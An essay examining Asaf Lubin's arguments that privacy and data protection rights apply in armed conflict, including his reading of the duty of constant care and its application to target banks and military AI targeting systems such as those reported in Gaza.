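# Asaf Lubin on privacy, data protection and artificial intelligence in armed conflict

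## The missing rules on personal data in the law of war

Asaf Lubin is a professor of law at Indiana University who writes on intelligence, cybersecurity and armed conflict. According to Just Security's profile *Asaf Lubin*, he was a military intelligence analyst in Israel and a fellow of Privacy International, a London group that campaigns against surveillance. Much of his work concerns personal data in wartime, such as fingerprints that soldiers take at checkpoints, calls that intelligence units intercept and location records that armies buy from data companies. Lubin argues that people keep rights over such data during a war, and that those rights limit how armed forces collect it and how they build and use artificial intelligence.

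### Two bodies of law

International humanitarian law, or the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Its main treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the wounded, the shipwrecked, prisoners and civilians in enemy hands, and the Additional Protocols of 1977. Human rights law protects individuals against states. Its central text on privacy is Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), which forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence. Kolb, Gaggioli and Kilibarda (2022) explain in *Research Handbook on Human Rights and Humanitarian Law* that the philosophies behind these two bodies of law sometimes conflict. Humanitarian law assumes that each side will try to weaken the other's military strength, and is meant to limit the resulting suffering. Human rights law starts from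 the individual, whose rights are either absolute or can be restricted only for narrow purposes that the law defines.

Most of the law on attacks consists of rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Under distinction, an attacker may target fighters and military objectives but not civilians, unless and for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Article 57(2) of Additional Protocol I, on precautions, requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

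Additional Protocol I covers international armed conflicts and binds only the states that have joined it. More than 170 states have joined, but not the United States or Israel. Customary law, which arises from general practice that states accept as law, still binds both countries to the core of these targeting rules. There is much less written law for civil wars and fights with armed groups.

Privacy and data protection overlap, and writers often treat them as one. Privacy shields a person from intrusion. Data protection rules require whoever holds personal data to collect it for a stated purpose, take no more than that purpose needs, keep it accurate and secure, delete it in time, and let the person see and correct it. A guard who copies a prisoner's family photographs for amusement invades the prisoner's privacy. An army that lawfully records the same prisoner's fingerprints and then leaves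 the file unsecured for ten years breaches data protection, even if nobody misuses the file. Argren (2024), in *What militaries need to know about data protection*, treats the two as separate rights, as the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights does in Articles 7 and 8. Human rights law generally treats data protection as part of privacy. The difference matters for Lubin because the Covenant has an article on privacy but none on data protection.

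### What the treaties leave out

Lubin points out in *Privacy and Data Protection in Times of Armed Conflict* that the Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907, the Geneva Conventions and the Additional Protocols never explicitly mention a right to privacy or to data protection. There is also no real mention of either right in the database of 161 customary rules kept by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war and publishes the standard commentaries on these treaties.

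Lubin gives the example of a prisoner of war who escapes and is recaptured. Article 92 of the Third Geneva Convention allows the captor to place such a prisoner under "special surveillance", provided the surveillance does not harm his health, takes place in a prisoner-of-war camp and removes none of the Convention's other safeguards. The article does not specify whether a camp commander may fit the prisoner with a tracker or search the contents of his phone, or how the prisoner could complain. When the ICRC revised its commentary in 2020, it added that some safeguards "can be found in international human rights law", without identifying them. In its 2004 opinion on the wall that Israel was building in the occupied Palestinian territory, the International Court of Justice likewise acknowledged that Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights applied there but did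 not explain what followed from it.

In Lubin's other example, the captain of the USNS *Mercy*, an American naval hospital ship, looks through the Geneva Conventions to find out how to protect patients' records in transmission. Lubin says Article 34 of the Second Geneva Convention requires "a reasonable level of security" for health data, but Argren traces that phrase to the ICRC's modern commentary, which draws on privacy guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. This small correction strengthens Lubin's point, because the 1949 article, read literally, bans the encryption that data protection would demand. It forbids hospital ships to possess or use a secret code, since a protected ship that could send coded messages could also spy. The commentary now accepts encryption as unavoidable.

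The gap is narrower than the missing words suggest, though. Article 27 of the Fourth Geneva Convention requires respect for civilians' persons, honour and family rights, and protects them from public curiosity. Argren takes provisions like these as evidence that the rights to privacy and data protection already exist in the law of war, and finds "a solid legal framework" there. An article about hospital ships and another about humane treatment are weak support for that conclusion. EJIL: Talk!'s *Data Protection in Humanitarian Action* more carefully reads the old articles as protecting people from certain harmful effects of data processing without giving them control over the data itself. Under this reading, a resident of occupied territory would have to show, for instance, that surveillance had disrupted daily life or driven people to censor themselves.

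Where no written rule applies, the treaties fall back on the Martens Clause, which leaves people under the protection of the laws of humanity and the public conscience. Buchan and Lubin (2022), in *The Rights to Privacy and Data Protection in Times of Armed Conflict*, call this "a poor substitute for tailored rules". Their book, a fifteen-chapter collection commissioned by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, is the first on the subject. In its foreword, Ann Väljataga argues that the omission cannot be deliberate, since the drafters could not have foreseen what personal data would become. A government lawyer could reply by citing Article 24 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, which expressly permits the measures necessary to obtain information about the enemy and the country. The drafters did consider intelligence gathering and allowed it, but they did not address what armies now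 do with the information afterwards, such as storing it for years, merging it with other files, sharing it with allies and running software over it.

### The argument of the 2022 chapter

Lubin's proposal for filling the gap appears in the closing chapter of the handbook that Kolb and colleagues edited. By Lubin's own summary, the argument goes:

1. Privacy and data protection are human rights.
2. Human rights law continues to apply in armed conflict.
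3. Whichever doctrine one adopts about how the two bodies of law apply together, these rights must therefore be read into the law of war.

The first premise holds for privacy because Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is binding treaty law, and both the United States and Israel have joined the Covenant. Argren credits Lubin with drawing five principles from Article 17: legality, necessity, proportionality, adequate safeguards and access to a remedy.

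The legal basis for data protection is weaker, as Lubin himself has acknowledged. Lubin (2022), in *Data Protection as an International Legal Obligation for International Organizations*, repeats an earlier admission that states disagree about the basics, which makes it difficult to show that any single data protection principle has become custom. That chapter is about the ICRC as a holder of data. In November 2021 hackers broke into servers that held its records on more than 515,000 people, including detainees and missing persons. The ICRC has had data protection rules since 2015 but regards them as good practice rather than a requirement of international law. Lubin urges it and similar bodies to declare that they follow such rules out of legal obligation, because custom grows only from practice of that kind. This advice would be pointless if the custom already existed. The safer way to support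 his first premise is to treat data protection as part of privacy, as the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, did in its 1988 comment on Article 17. Such comments carry weight but do not bind states.

The second premise rests on the International Court of Justice, which held in 1996, 2004 and 2005 that human rights treaties do not lapse when war begins. Lawyers call this concurrent application. States may still suspend the right to privacy, to the extent strictly necessary, in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The Covenant's reach abroad is also disputed. It protects individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", which the United States and Israel read as excluding what they do outside their own borders. The Court and the Human Rights Committee disagree. For occupied territory, EJIL: Talk! reports broad though not universal agreement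 that human rights law applies. The case is harder when a foreign army taps someone's phone from a thousand kilometres away, with no soldiers nearby, because it is far from obvious that this person is within the army's jurisdiction.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Pejic, Milanovic, Ustaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Rights to Privacy and Data Protection in Times of Armed Conflict*, discussed Buchan and Lubin's book for the *International Review of the Red Cross*. In that discussion, Marko Milanovic, a professor at Reading, gave the best short defence of this step. Under the principle of *lex specialis*, a more specific rule prevails over a general one. The law of war has detailed rules on killing and detention that can prevail in this way, but it has almost none on privacy, so nothing displaces Article 17. Lawyers who prefer to interpret each treaty in the light of the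 other reach a similar conclusion by using Article 17 to give content to open phrases such as "respect for their persons".

Some governments accept neither view and hold that the law of war displaces human rights law on the battlefield. In their view, they are free to act where the law of war has no rule on personal data. Lubin's "whichever doctrine" covers disagreements among people who already accept that both bodies of law apply at the same time, but it gives those who reject this no reason to change their minds.

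Lubin's wording also shifts from the claim that Article 17 applies in wartime to the claim that the law of war contains a privacy rule. If nothing in the law of war displaces Article 17, it applies in wartime as human rights law, but the second claim does not follow. Unlike a human rights rule that applies alongside the law of war, a privacy rule within it would bind a state that denies that the Covenant applies abroad, and could bind armed groups, which human rights treaties do not address. To support the second claim, Lubin needs a provision of humanitarian law that can include such a rule, and in later work he proposes the duty of constant care.

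### Three people with duties

In the chapter, Lubin tests the argument on three cases, chosen because the duties fall on different people in each: a belligerent occupier, a commander who selects targets, and an investigator after the war.

The case for applying human rights law abroad is strongest under occupation, because the occupier controls the territory. Omar Yousef Shehabi, who wrote the chapter on occupation in Buchan and Lubin, uses the occupied Palestinian territory as his case study and covers biometric identity cards, facial recognition at checkpoints, "smart" video surveillance and spyware. EJIL: Talk! sets out what the law would require of such an occupier. Article 43 of the Hague Regulations obliges it to maintain public order and civil life, so data collection that disturbs daily life more than security requires is unlawful. Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention bans collective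 punishment, which would include surveillance meant to punish a community for the acts of a few. Human rights law also requires a clear and accessible legal basis for the database, data that is accurate and relevant to a legitimate aim, and a reasonable limit on how long the occupier keeps it. The European Court of Human Rights derived these tests from the right to private life in cases such as *S. and Marper v United Kingdom*, where the British police had kept the fingerprints and DNA of people who had not been convicted. By that standard, soldiers at a checkpoint might compare every face with a list of wanted people, but could not store everyone else's face indefinitely.

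The commander is in an odder position, because the law of war pushes him to collect more data. He cannot verify that a house holds fighters without finding out who lives there. Leah West's chapter on facial recognition, in the same volume, deals with this tension between legal duties that call for surveillance in war and duties that restrict it. Applied to intercepted calls, Lubin's five principles would require the commander to have legal authority, a military reason, limits on how many bystanders' calls his unit sweeps in, secure storage, and some avenue of complaint for people whose privacy he violated. For bulk interception, Argren notes, the European Court also requires independent authorisation at the outset and review afterwards. Argren also quotes the view that an army should delete data by the end of the operation in which it gathered them.

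Some of this is workable, since armies can secure their servers and write down their authority to intercept. Deletion is harder to imagine, because intelligence officers keep intercepts in case they need them for the next operation. Remedies are also difficult, since people can't seek one unless they find out that someone listened. In the 2023 discussion, Jelena Pejic, for many years a senior legal adviser at the ICRC, saw a significant practical difference between what armies could do for privacy in the middle of hostilities and what they could do for people they hold in detention. Privacy would therefore be much easier to protect for Lubin's prisoner under special surveillance than for his commander.

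Investigators collect phones, videos and message archives to prove crimes. A witness's phone may hold private information about a hundred people who have nothing to do with the case. Kristina Hellwig's chapter in the volume examines whether the International Criminal Court's rules on digital evidence are compatible with the right to privacy. The Court is not a party to the Covenant, but Article 21(3) of its Statute requires the judges to apply the law consistently with internationally recognised human rights. Article 69(7) requires them to exclude evidence obtained in violation of those rights if the violation casts substantial doubt on its reliability or if admitting it would seriously damage the integrity of the proceedings. An investigator who hacks an account without authority therefore puts the prosecution at risk. Because these duties come from human rights law and the Court's Statute,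 and humanitarian law adds almost nothing to them, the example does little to support the claim that privacy belongs inside the law of war.

### Objections and replies

Pejic asked what Lubin and his co-authors mean by human rights "law". Few binding rules apply worldwide, and the stricter regional rules apply only within their regions. There is plenty of non-binding guidance, but hardly any of it considers armed conflict. Even the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's 2016 law and the model for many others, does not cover national security. Eduardo Ustaran, a data protection lawyer on the same panel, thought that armies could still adapt its principles, with quicker impact assessments and a sharper focus on security. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer Pejic's question about which rules bind armies. Convention 108+, a revised Council of Europe treaty on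 data protection, would come closer to an answer because it contains no blanket exemption for the military, but it had not entered into force when EJIL: Talk! discussed it.

Pejic's second question was about consent, which she called a cornerstone of data protection in peacetime. A detainee cannot freely agree to a fingerprint scan, and armies don't ask the enemy's permission to intercept radio communications. But consent is only one of six grounds on which the GDPR allows processing. Others include legal obligation and tasks in the public interest, which tax offices and police forces rely on every day, and an army could do the same. Data protection would then lose much of what makes it attractive, the individual's say over the data, and become a code of good conduct for the institution that holds it.

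Shehabi's doubt is about enforcement. European data protection depends on independent regulators with power to compel whoever holds the data. Lubin's *Data in war* quotes Shehabi's verdict that this model fits military occupation neither in theory nor in practice. An occupier governs by force over people who did not choose it, and a regulator it appoints would hardly be independent. Under this objection, the limits on collection and retention remain, but without the usual means of enforcing them. Tim Cochrane's chapter in Buchan and Lubin offers a partial alternative for people whose adversary is Australia, Canada, New Zealand or the United Kingdom. He finds that people can to some extent use domestic law in those countries to demand the data that the armed forces hold on them, and he applies this to conflicts abroad.

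Milanovic shares Lubin's goal but doubts part of his method. He thinks states are highly unlikely to agree on new humanitarian rules about privacy, and he sees "very little material here that can evolve" in the old ones. In his view, most of the protection must therefore come from human rights law, which courts will have to apply flexibly enough to fit a war. He adds that this approach avoids a long dispute among humanitarian lawyers over whether data counts as an "object", so that deleting civilian data could be an attack on a civilian object. Under human rights law, destroying someone's records can violate privacy whether or not data is an object. Milanovic's position fits Lubin's premises better than Lubin's own conclusion does, but it leaves this protection open to challenge from states that say the Covenant does not apply to their soldiers abroad.

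Mary Ellen O'Connell (2022) goes further than either of them, arguing in *Data Privacy Rights* that people keep these rights in armed conflict, with the same protection as in peacetime. One of her reasons, as Buchan and Lubin summarise it, is that personal data plays no role in the physical fighting. Lubin's argument does not depend on this claim, which is hard to believe when armies find people by their phones and the US Department of Defense, according to the introduction to the same volume, treats data as a strategic asset.

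Lubin's own earlier work seems at first to pose a bigger problem for his argument. In *We Only Spy on Foreigners* (2018), he called the universal right to privacy a myth. He observed that states routinely protect people at home better than people abroad, and that the public approves. In a survey for Amnesty International of about 15,000 people in 13 countries, 45% favoured their government monitoring foreign nationals, while 26% favoured it monitoring citizens. Lubin defended part of this difference in protection. If foreigners have a weaker claim to privacy in peacetime, it seems strange that enemy civilians should have a strong one in war.

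The two positions are compatible if the wartime claim is read modestly. In the 2018 article, Lubin argued for different standards abroad, not for an absence of standards. He objected that human rights advocates who insisted on identical treatment were losing the chance to win foreigners any protection. His proposed framework keeps legality, oversight and remedies, but it rules out O'Connell's equality between war and peace and the wholesale transfer of European case law to a battlefield. One of his arguments applies poorly to war. He justified lower protection abroad partly on the ground that abuse of the data could do less harm to people there than to people at home. In war it can do more, since a foreign army that misreads an intercepted call may kill the caller.

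Recent work has settled little of this. In 2025 the European Court of Human Rights, in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v Russia*, dealt with the systematic collection of data on the political views of people in occupied territory, so the facts Lubin writes about are now reaching judges. Lillieroth Charalambous (2026), in *Biometric Surveillance and the Law of Occupation*, a master's thesis from Lund, still has to piece together an occupied population's protections from humanitarian law, human rights law and data protection law. *Data and the dead*, an article on identifying those killed in war, finds that humanitarian organisations have detailed data policies while the duties of states are "far less clear". According to EJIL: Talk!, some states will probably answer that the law of war comes first, or that security needs override peacetime standards, and outsiders can rarely check such claims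 because the evidence is secret.

Pejic said in 2023 that, as far as she knew, militaries had not meaningfully engaged with the matter. Lubin has called for new legal frameworks, developed through consultations that the United Nations, the ICRC or the European Data Protection Board might lead, with model language for states to copy into their military manuals. Lawyers treat such manuals as evidence of what states accept as law, so if a few included rules on personal data, they would provide some of the state practice that his first premise lacks.

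## The duty of constant care as a data protection rule

Lubin relies on one sentence in Additional Protocol I to place privacy within the law of war itself. Article 57(1) provides, "In the conduct of military operations, constant care shall be taken to spare the ..." The Protocol does not define "military operations", "constant care" or "spare". It defines the narrower term "attacks" as acts of violence against the adversary, and the drafters used that term for the detailed precautions in Article 57(2).

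Lubin's chapter "The Duty of Constant Care and Data Protection in War" (2024) argues that the duty offers more promise for protecting data than any other written or customary rule of humanitarian law. He summarised the chapter in *Algorithms of Care*, a post for the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point. The chapter examines whether the duty is customary law, which activities trigger it, when it applies, which harms it covers, and when a commander breaches it.

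### Customary status

Lubin answers "definitively yes" to the question of whether the duty is customary law. This matters because only custom could bind the United States and Israel to it. He cites *Kupreškić*, a 2000 judgment in which the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that the rule embodied "general pre-existing norms" and that no state appeared to contest it. He also cites rule 15 of the ICRC's study of customary law, which extends the duty to civil wars. If that is right, armed groups owe it too.

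*Kupreškić* is good authority for a rule about attacks, but the case did not concern intelligence files. It arose from the assault of 16 April 1993 on Ahmići, a village in central Bosnia, where Croat forces killed Muslim residents in their homes. According to the tribunal's summary, the ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Zoran Kupreskic* (2000), the judges addressed the rule while discussing incidental harm to civilians from attacks on military targets. In the excerpts in the ICRC's *Charges*, they treat Articles 57 and 58 together, mention "the corresponding customary rules", and call the prescriptions of both articles "loose".

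One part of the judgment does help Lubin's argument. The judges held that when a rule is imprecise, the Martens Clause requires interpreting it to expand the protection of civilians. They gave the example of repeated attacks, each of doubtful legality, whose cumulative effect may be unlawful even if no single attack clearly is. A defender of Lubin could argue the same about surveillance, since intercepting calls for ten years may do great harm even though intercepting one does little. But the judges were narrowing the discretion to attack, and the tribunal did not treat even its own earlier decisions as a binding source of law.

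Michael Schmitt, a leading scholar of the law of war who wrote for the same 2024 volume, calls it "an open question" whether Article 57(1) restates customary law. He thinks that even if the duty covers all military operations, its precise meaning in concrete situations is uncertain. Lubin writes that he shares these concerns, which is hard to reconcile with his answer of "definitively yes". He attributes the uncertainty to the drafting history, which the ICRC's commentary describes as a "laborious compromise", and expects some doubt to remain unless states codify the duty further. Perhaps he means that the duty is customary law but its content is unsettled. If so, the United States and Israel would be bound to take care, but the duty would not require them to handle data in any particular way.

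### Which activities count, and when

Lubin reads "military operations" to include every military activity with a nexus to combat, and therefore gathering and managing data to support combat. He repeats the chapter's wording in his 2025 article *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*. On his reading, the duty covers intelligence collection "in any of its forms" and by any actor, including private contractors and civilian agencies, as long as someone collects, stores, processes or disseminates the information "with the general purpose of advancing combat".

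The view that the duty of constant care extends beyond attacks has decent support. Eliza Watt, a lecturer at Middlesex University, assembles it in the CCDCOE's *The Rights to Privacy and Data Protection in Armed Conflict* (2022), the collection that Buchan and Lubin edited. The ICRC's 1987 commentary defines the relevant operations as "any movements, manoeuvres and other activities whatsoever" that armed forces carry out with a view to combat. In the British military manual, "military operations" is also wider than "attack", and commanders are to bear in mind how their plans will affect civilians. Both texts can cover soldiers who gather intelligence. Lubin goes further by including civilian agencies and contractors, since the commentary's definition covers only what the armed forces do and the manual's examples are the movement and deployment of troops.

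Lubin proposes a "proximity test" to decide whether an informational activity falls under the duty, based on how closely the activity relates to military combat objectives. He sets no threshold, and he concedes that the test is subjective and that it is hard to apply because data moves between users and purposes.

The duty of constant care clearly applies to a drone crew that films a village for three days before a raid to learn which houses hold fighters. Because the crew gathers the footage for a specific planned raid, it must take care when filming and when handling the footage afterwards.

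Commercial location data is a much harder case. Eduardo Ustaran raised military purchases of such data in the 2023 discussion of Buchan and Lubin's book. Suppose a civilian intelligence agency buys records of people's movements, taken from phone apps, to trace smugglers. Two years later a war begins, and targeting officers use the same records to work out where suspected fighters sleep. Under the chapter's wording, the duty does not cover the purchase, because its purpose was policing, so the agency would not have to ask whether it needed the movements of a whole city. The duty does cover the later processing, so the officers would have to check how old the records are and whether each phone still belongs to the same person.

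The answer changes if the agency also thought that the records might be useful in a future war. But intelligence agencies can say that about nearly everything they buy, so a test that counted this motive would exclude very little. To apply the test, outsiders would also need to know the agency's purpose, which it probably recorded in a classified file, if at all. Lubin acknowledges that data gathered for other reasons and later used in combat raises complex questions, which he leaves to case-by-case analysis.

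Lubin takes "constant" to mean that the duty has no temporal limits and so applies in peace as well as war. He draws on the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, in which international experts restated the law on cyber operations in 2017 and described the duty as continuing throughout an operation. However, that description does not extend the duty to times when there is no operation. Under Article 3 of the Protocol, the treaty applies from the beginning of a conflict or occupation, except for provisions that apply at all times. Lubin wrote in 2025 that lawyers generally understand humanitarian law to apply only during hostilities.

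Lubin's practical argument is stronger. Armies compile target lists in peacetime because they need them on the first day of a war, and they cannot repair years of neglected files overnight. A government lawyer could accept this and still argue that the breach occurs only when a commander relies on a bad file to attack, and that the earlier neglect is just evidence against the army. Lubin's argument requires the neglect itself to be a breach, even if no war follows.

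### From target files to data protection

Lubin's argument for applying data protection rules to targeting starts with the Article 57(2) duty to verify targets. In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor concluded that this duty requires commanders to "set up an effective intelligence gathering system". Such a system is effective only if its files are accurate and current. Accuracy is also a principle of the GDPR, which requires whoever holds personal data to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate entries without delay. Lubin infers that the law of war already contains one data protection rule, and asks why the duty of constant care should not introduce others.

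Lubin's main example is the target bank, a set of files that an armed force keeps and updates on places or people it may later attack. A card in the bank might give a building's coordinates, its military value, the sensitive sites nearby and a preliminary judgment on proportionality. Suppose analysts correctly record a building as a weapons store, but the weapons are later removed and a kindergarten opens there. If nobody rechecks the card before war breaks out, a commander may rely on it and bomb the kindergarten.

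In a similar case from the campaign that the committee reviewed, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, killing three people. Intelligence officials had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military supply office, and their databases still placed the embassy at its old address.

In the kindergarten example, Article 57(2) alone would make the strike unlawful if a feasible check would have revealed the children. Constant care would add a duty to keep checking the card during the years when nobody is planning an attack. The committee's reading is only advice to a prosecutor, but Lubin's reasoning holds up to this point, since it is hard to see how an army could verify targets without such a system, or how the system could work with outdated files.

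The comparison with the GDPR is looser. Data protection law requires a file to be accurate in order to protect the person it describes. The card describes a building and may contain no personal data at all, even about the children whom an accurate card would save. The duty to verify also doesn't give anyone a right to see or correct the card. The analogy works better when the card concerns a person, such as a suspected fighter identified by name, phone number and home address, because the person it misdescribes is then also the person the army may kill.

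Lubin offers little argument for extending the duty from accuracy to the other data protection principles beyond asking "why not?". His chapter discusses legality, storage specification and data integrity, and his summary adds confidentiality, purpose limitation, fairness and accountability as candidates. Because Lubin doubts that data protection is customary law, each of these principles would have to get its legal force from Article 57 itself.

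The duty of constant care plausibly includes data security. An enemy who alters the coordinates in a target bank can redirect a strike onto civilians, so an army that must verify its targets must also protect its files against tampering.

The duty to verify gives much weaker support to limits on storage. An analyst who has ten years of photographs of a building is more likely to notice that lorries have stopped arriving and a playground has appeared. The duty therefore gives an army a reason to keep old data, properly dated. It would favour deletion only where an old entry might mislead someone and nobody can correct it.

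Purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose should not serve an incompatible one, can even conflict with the duty to verify. Suppose the education ministry's register of kindergartens, compiled to pay teachers, lists the former weapons store. A commander who has access to the register and fails to consult it has not done everything feasible to verify the target. Purpose limitation could usefully forbid other uses of civilian data, such as searching a register of food aid to find out where fighters' families live, but nothing in Article 57 distinguishes between the two kinds of use. The Lieber Institute's *Privacy vs. Precaution in Future Armed Conflict* accordingly quotes the sentence on constant care among the precautionary duties that make commanders want more information. It argues that this need cannot override the privacy of an entire population, but it draws the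 right to privacy from human rights law.

### What it means to spare civilians

Protection for most of the digital rights that concern Lubin depends on how the word "spare" is read. He argues that it covers not only death and destruction but also invasions of privacy, loss of anonymity and restrictions on free expression. He cites Article 58, which requires the defending side to protect civilians under its control against the "dangers resulting from military operations", and reasons that dangers are a broader category than damage. He also cites General Assembly Resolution 2675 of 1970, which calls for every effort to spare civilians "from the ravages of war".

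The word "dangers" does not support so broad a reading. A danger differs from damage in that the harm has not happened yet, not in the kind of harm involved. Article 58 directs defenders to keep military sites out of crowded areas and to move civilians away from them, so the drafters evidently had bombs and shells in mind. Article 51(1) might support Lubin's argument better, since it gives civilians general protection against dangers arising from military operations and binds attackers as well as defenders. But the rules that give effect to this protection mostly concern attacks and threats of violence. The resolution adds little, because the same sentence goes on to call for precautions against injury, loss or damage.

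Watt admits more openly that the precautions listed in Article 57(2) suggest the drafters were thinking of physical harm, but she argues that the duty should extend further. She writes about prolonged drone surveillance, drawing on reports from American law school clinics about north-west Pakistan. People living under American drones there suffered anxiety and post-traumatic stress, and some became unwilling to attend funerals. This harm is serious, and closer to injury than a loss of anonymity is. But the drones also fired missiles, so it is hard to tell from the reports how much of the harm came from being watched and how much from the fear of being killed.

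On a narrower reading, which needs no argument about dignity, "spare" covers careless handling of data that leads to physical harm. If an army keeps a list of residents who have given it information, and the enemy steals the list, those residents may be killed, which is the kind of harm the drafters had in mind. Lubin comes close to this reading when he calls dignity and autonomy "gatekeepers", whose loss makes assaults on the body easier. The narrower reading would oblige an army to secure the list, but would not protect a person whom the army has merely watched.

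### When a commander breaches the duty

In Lubin's view, the duty requires a commander to weigh the importance of the rights at risk against that of the military activity, consider alternatives, and sometimes accept more danger to his own troops. A commander may breach the duty by failing to consider these factors adequately when planning or carrying out an operation. Lubin compares the duty with the obligation of "due regard" in the law of the sea, under which states using the same waters must take account of one another's interests.

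Lubin gives the example of an occupier that collects extensive personal data from civilians and neglects basic cybersecurity, so that a foreseeable leak harms them. The occupier is at fault for neglecting security rather than for collecting the data. Such neglect might mean leaving a known flaw unpatched, which is how hackers entered the ICRC's servers in 2021. An occupier could hardly claim that it lacked the means to fix such a flaw.

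It is less clear whether Article 57(1) covers the occupier's database at all. The database passes the proximity test if soldiers use it at checkpoints to find fighters. But if officials use it to issue building permits, it has little to do with combat, and the residents would have to rely on the law of occupation and human rights law, even though a leak could hurt them just as badly.

Constant care also does not require an army to achieve any particular result. A study group of the International Law Association, which Watt quotes, describes it as an "obligation of conduct" that calls for due diligence, so an army that took reasonable precautions and was hacked anyway would have complied. Argren argues that privacy and data protection in war require obligations of result as well, under which some outcomes are unlawful however careful the army was.

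### What states have said

Watt would have the duty require more than Lubin would. She wants limits on where and for how long drones may conduct surveillance, and proposes starting with the eight safeguards that the European Court of Human Rights set for bulk interception in 2021. She would also apply the principle of transparency, which forbids secret data processing, but no army could follow that rule and still conduct reconnaissance. Her chapter is not independent support for Lubin's reading, because she quotes his then unpublished draft for several of her main points.

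Pejic said in the 2023 discussion that Watt's argument had struck her, and added that "it would be useful to know what States may think". The lack of evidence on this point is a serious weakness, because the practice of the parties to a treaty can establish what its words mean. Neither Watt nor Lubin cites a government that has accepted Article 57(1) as a rule about personal data. The British manual comes closest, but it does not go that far. Laura Dickinson, who co-edited the Lieber Institute's *Big Data and Armed Conflict* (2024), leaves open in that volume whether the rules on targeting and other operations extend to data retention and privacy at all. She expects that states may well answer differently.

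Lubin describes his proposal with varying confidence. In the summary of his chapter, he calls constant care "the only possible lighthouse" for armies that handle data. In 2025 he called the obligations he derives from it a "progressive interpretation" of the treaties, and acknowledged that a text from 1977 was written without data protection or cybersecurity in mind. He offers the duty as a "temporary gap filler" until states write fuller rules. If Milanovic is right that they probably won't, the stopgap would have to last a long time, even though states never agreed to it.

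## Obligations for AI systems that help choose targets

An analyst wrote the card in Lubin's target bank, and a second analyst could reread it and find the mistake. Armies now also use AI decision-support systems, which analyse data and give recommendations or alerts to the people who decide on attacks. Lubin wants privacy and data protection to govern how armies both build and use these systems.

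### How a name reaches a commander

To build a system that looks for members of an armed group, intelligence units might collect phone records, intercepted calls, drone footage and social media posts, which engineers link into a record for each person. They train a model on the records of people whom analysts have already labelled as members or civilians, and the model learns patterns associated with membership, such as frequent changes of phone. It then scores everyone else in the database. An analyst checks the names that score above a threshold set by an officer, and a commander then decides whether to attack. Other software may locate the person by matching their name to a phone or a face, and estimate how many other people are in the building.

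Most of the personal data in such a system is about people who are not fighters. The model needs civilians' records to learn how civilians differ from members of an armed group, and it has to score a whole population to find a few thousand members.

The threshold makes a large difference to how many civilians the system flags. Suppose it scores a million adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. At a strict threshold, it flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of the civilians. The list then has 27,000 fighters and 9,700 civilians, so about one in four people on it is a civilian. If an officer loosens the threshold so that the same software flags 95% of the fighters and 5% of the civilians, the list grows to 28,500 fighters and 48,500 civilians.

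Lubin and Omar Yousef Shehabi complained in *Algorithms of War* (2024), a post on the Lieber Institute's blog Articles of War, that lawyers had mostly debated lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. Meanwhile, armies were putting AI to more ordinary uses that already influenced whom they attacked. Tal Mimran and three co-authors, who are more sympathetic to the Israeli military, made a similar point in *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), on the same blog. The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons discusses only weapons, so its remit excludes programs that recommend targets to a commander.

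Lubin (2024), in *Big data and the future of belligerency*, a chapter in a handbook on warfare and AI, applies the rights to privacy and data protection to wartime AI. The handbook's editors, Geiß and Lahmann (2024), write in *Introduction to Research Handbook on Warfare and Artificial Intelligence* that machine learning is well known to require vast amounts of data, much of it personal, but that scholars have not always analysed what this means for armies. They say Lubin shows "one way" to apply the two rights when militaries acquire and analyse big data. Lubin sets out particular duties for AI in his post with Shehabi, a 2022 article on intelligence agencies, and his summary of the constant care chapter.

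### The systems in Gaza

Shehabi and Lubin discussed three Israeli programs, cautioning that very little about them was public and that they had to rely on some military publicity and investigative reporting. The Alchemist sends alerts about nearby threats to unit commanders' tablets. The Gospel recommends targets to brigade and division commanders, who can verify or reject them with analysts' help. Depth of Wisdom mapped Gaza's tunnels, including their depth and thickness. The privacy argument applies less to mapping tunnels, which may need little personal data, than to recommending the bombing of a militant's home, which needs a great deal.

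Mimran and colleagues reported that an Israeli tool first used in 2021 to identify Hamas missile commanders and anti-tank operatives had produced 200 target options in the war that began in October 2023. The tool took seconds to do what would have taken many analysts weeks. They stressed that commanders could disregard the Gospel's recommendations and had to authorise every target.

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, relying on six anonymous intelligence officers, described another system, Lavender, which scored people on how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. In a later post on Articles of War, Andersin gives the reported figures as some 37,000 recommendations in the first six weeks of the war and an error rate of 10%. If that rate held across the list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds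 on a name, mainly to check that the target was a man.

The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. It also denied using AI to predict whether a person was a terrorist. Both sides therefore agree that the database exists and that a human approved each strike, but they disagree about how much checking took place. Outsiders cannot settle that disagreement without the military's records.

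The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had trained a large language model on a huge collection of intercepted Palestinian conversations so that officers could ask it about people under surveillance. The model was still in training in late 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the unit had since started using it. The same outlets reported in August 2025 that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. Microsoft found evidence supporting parts of the report and cut off the unit's access to some services that September.

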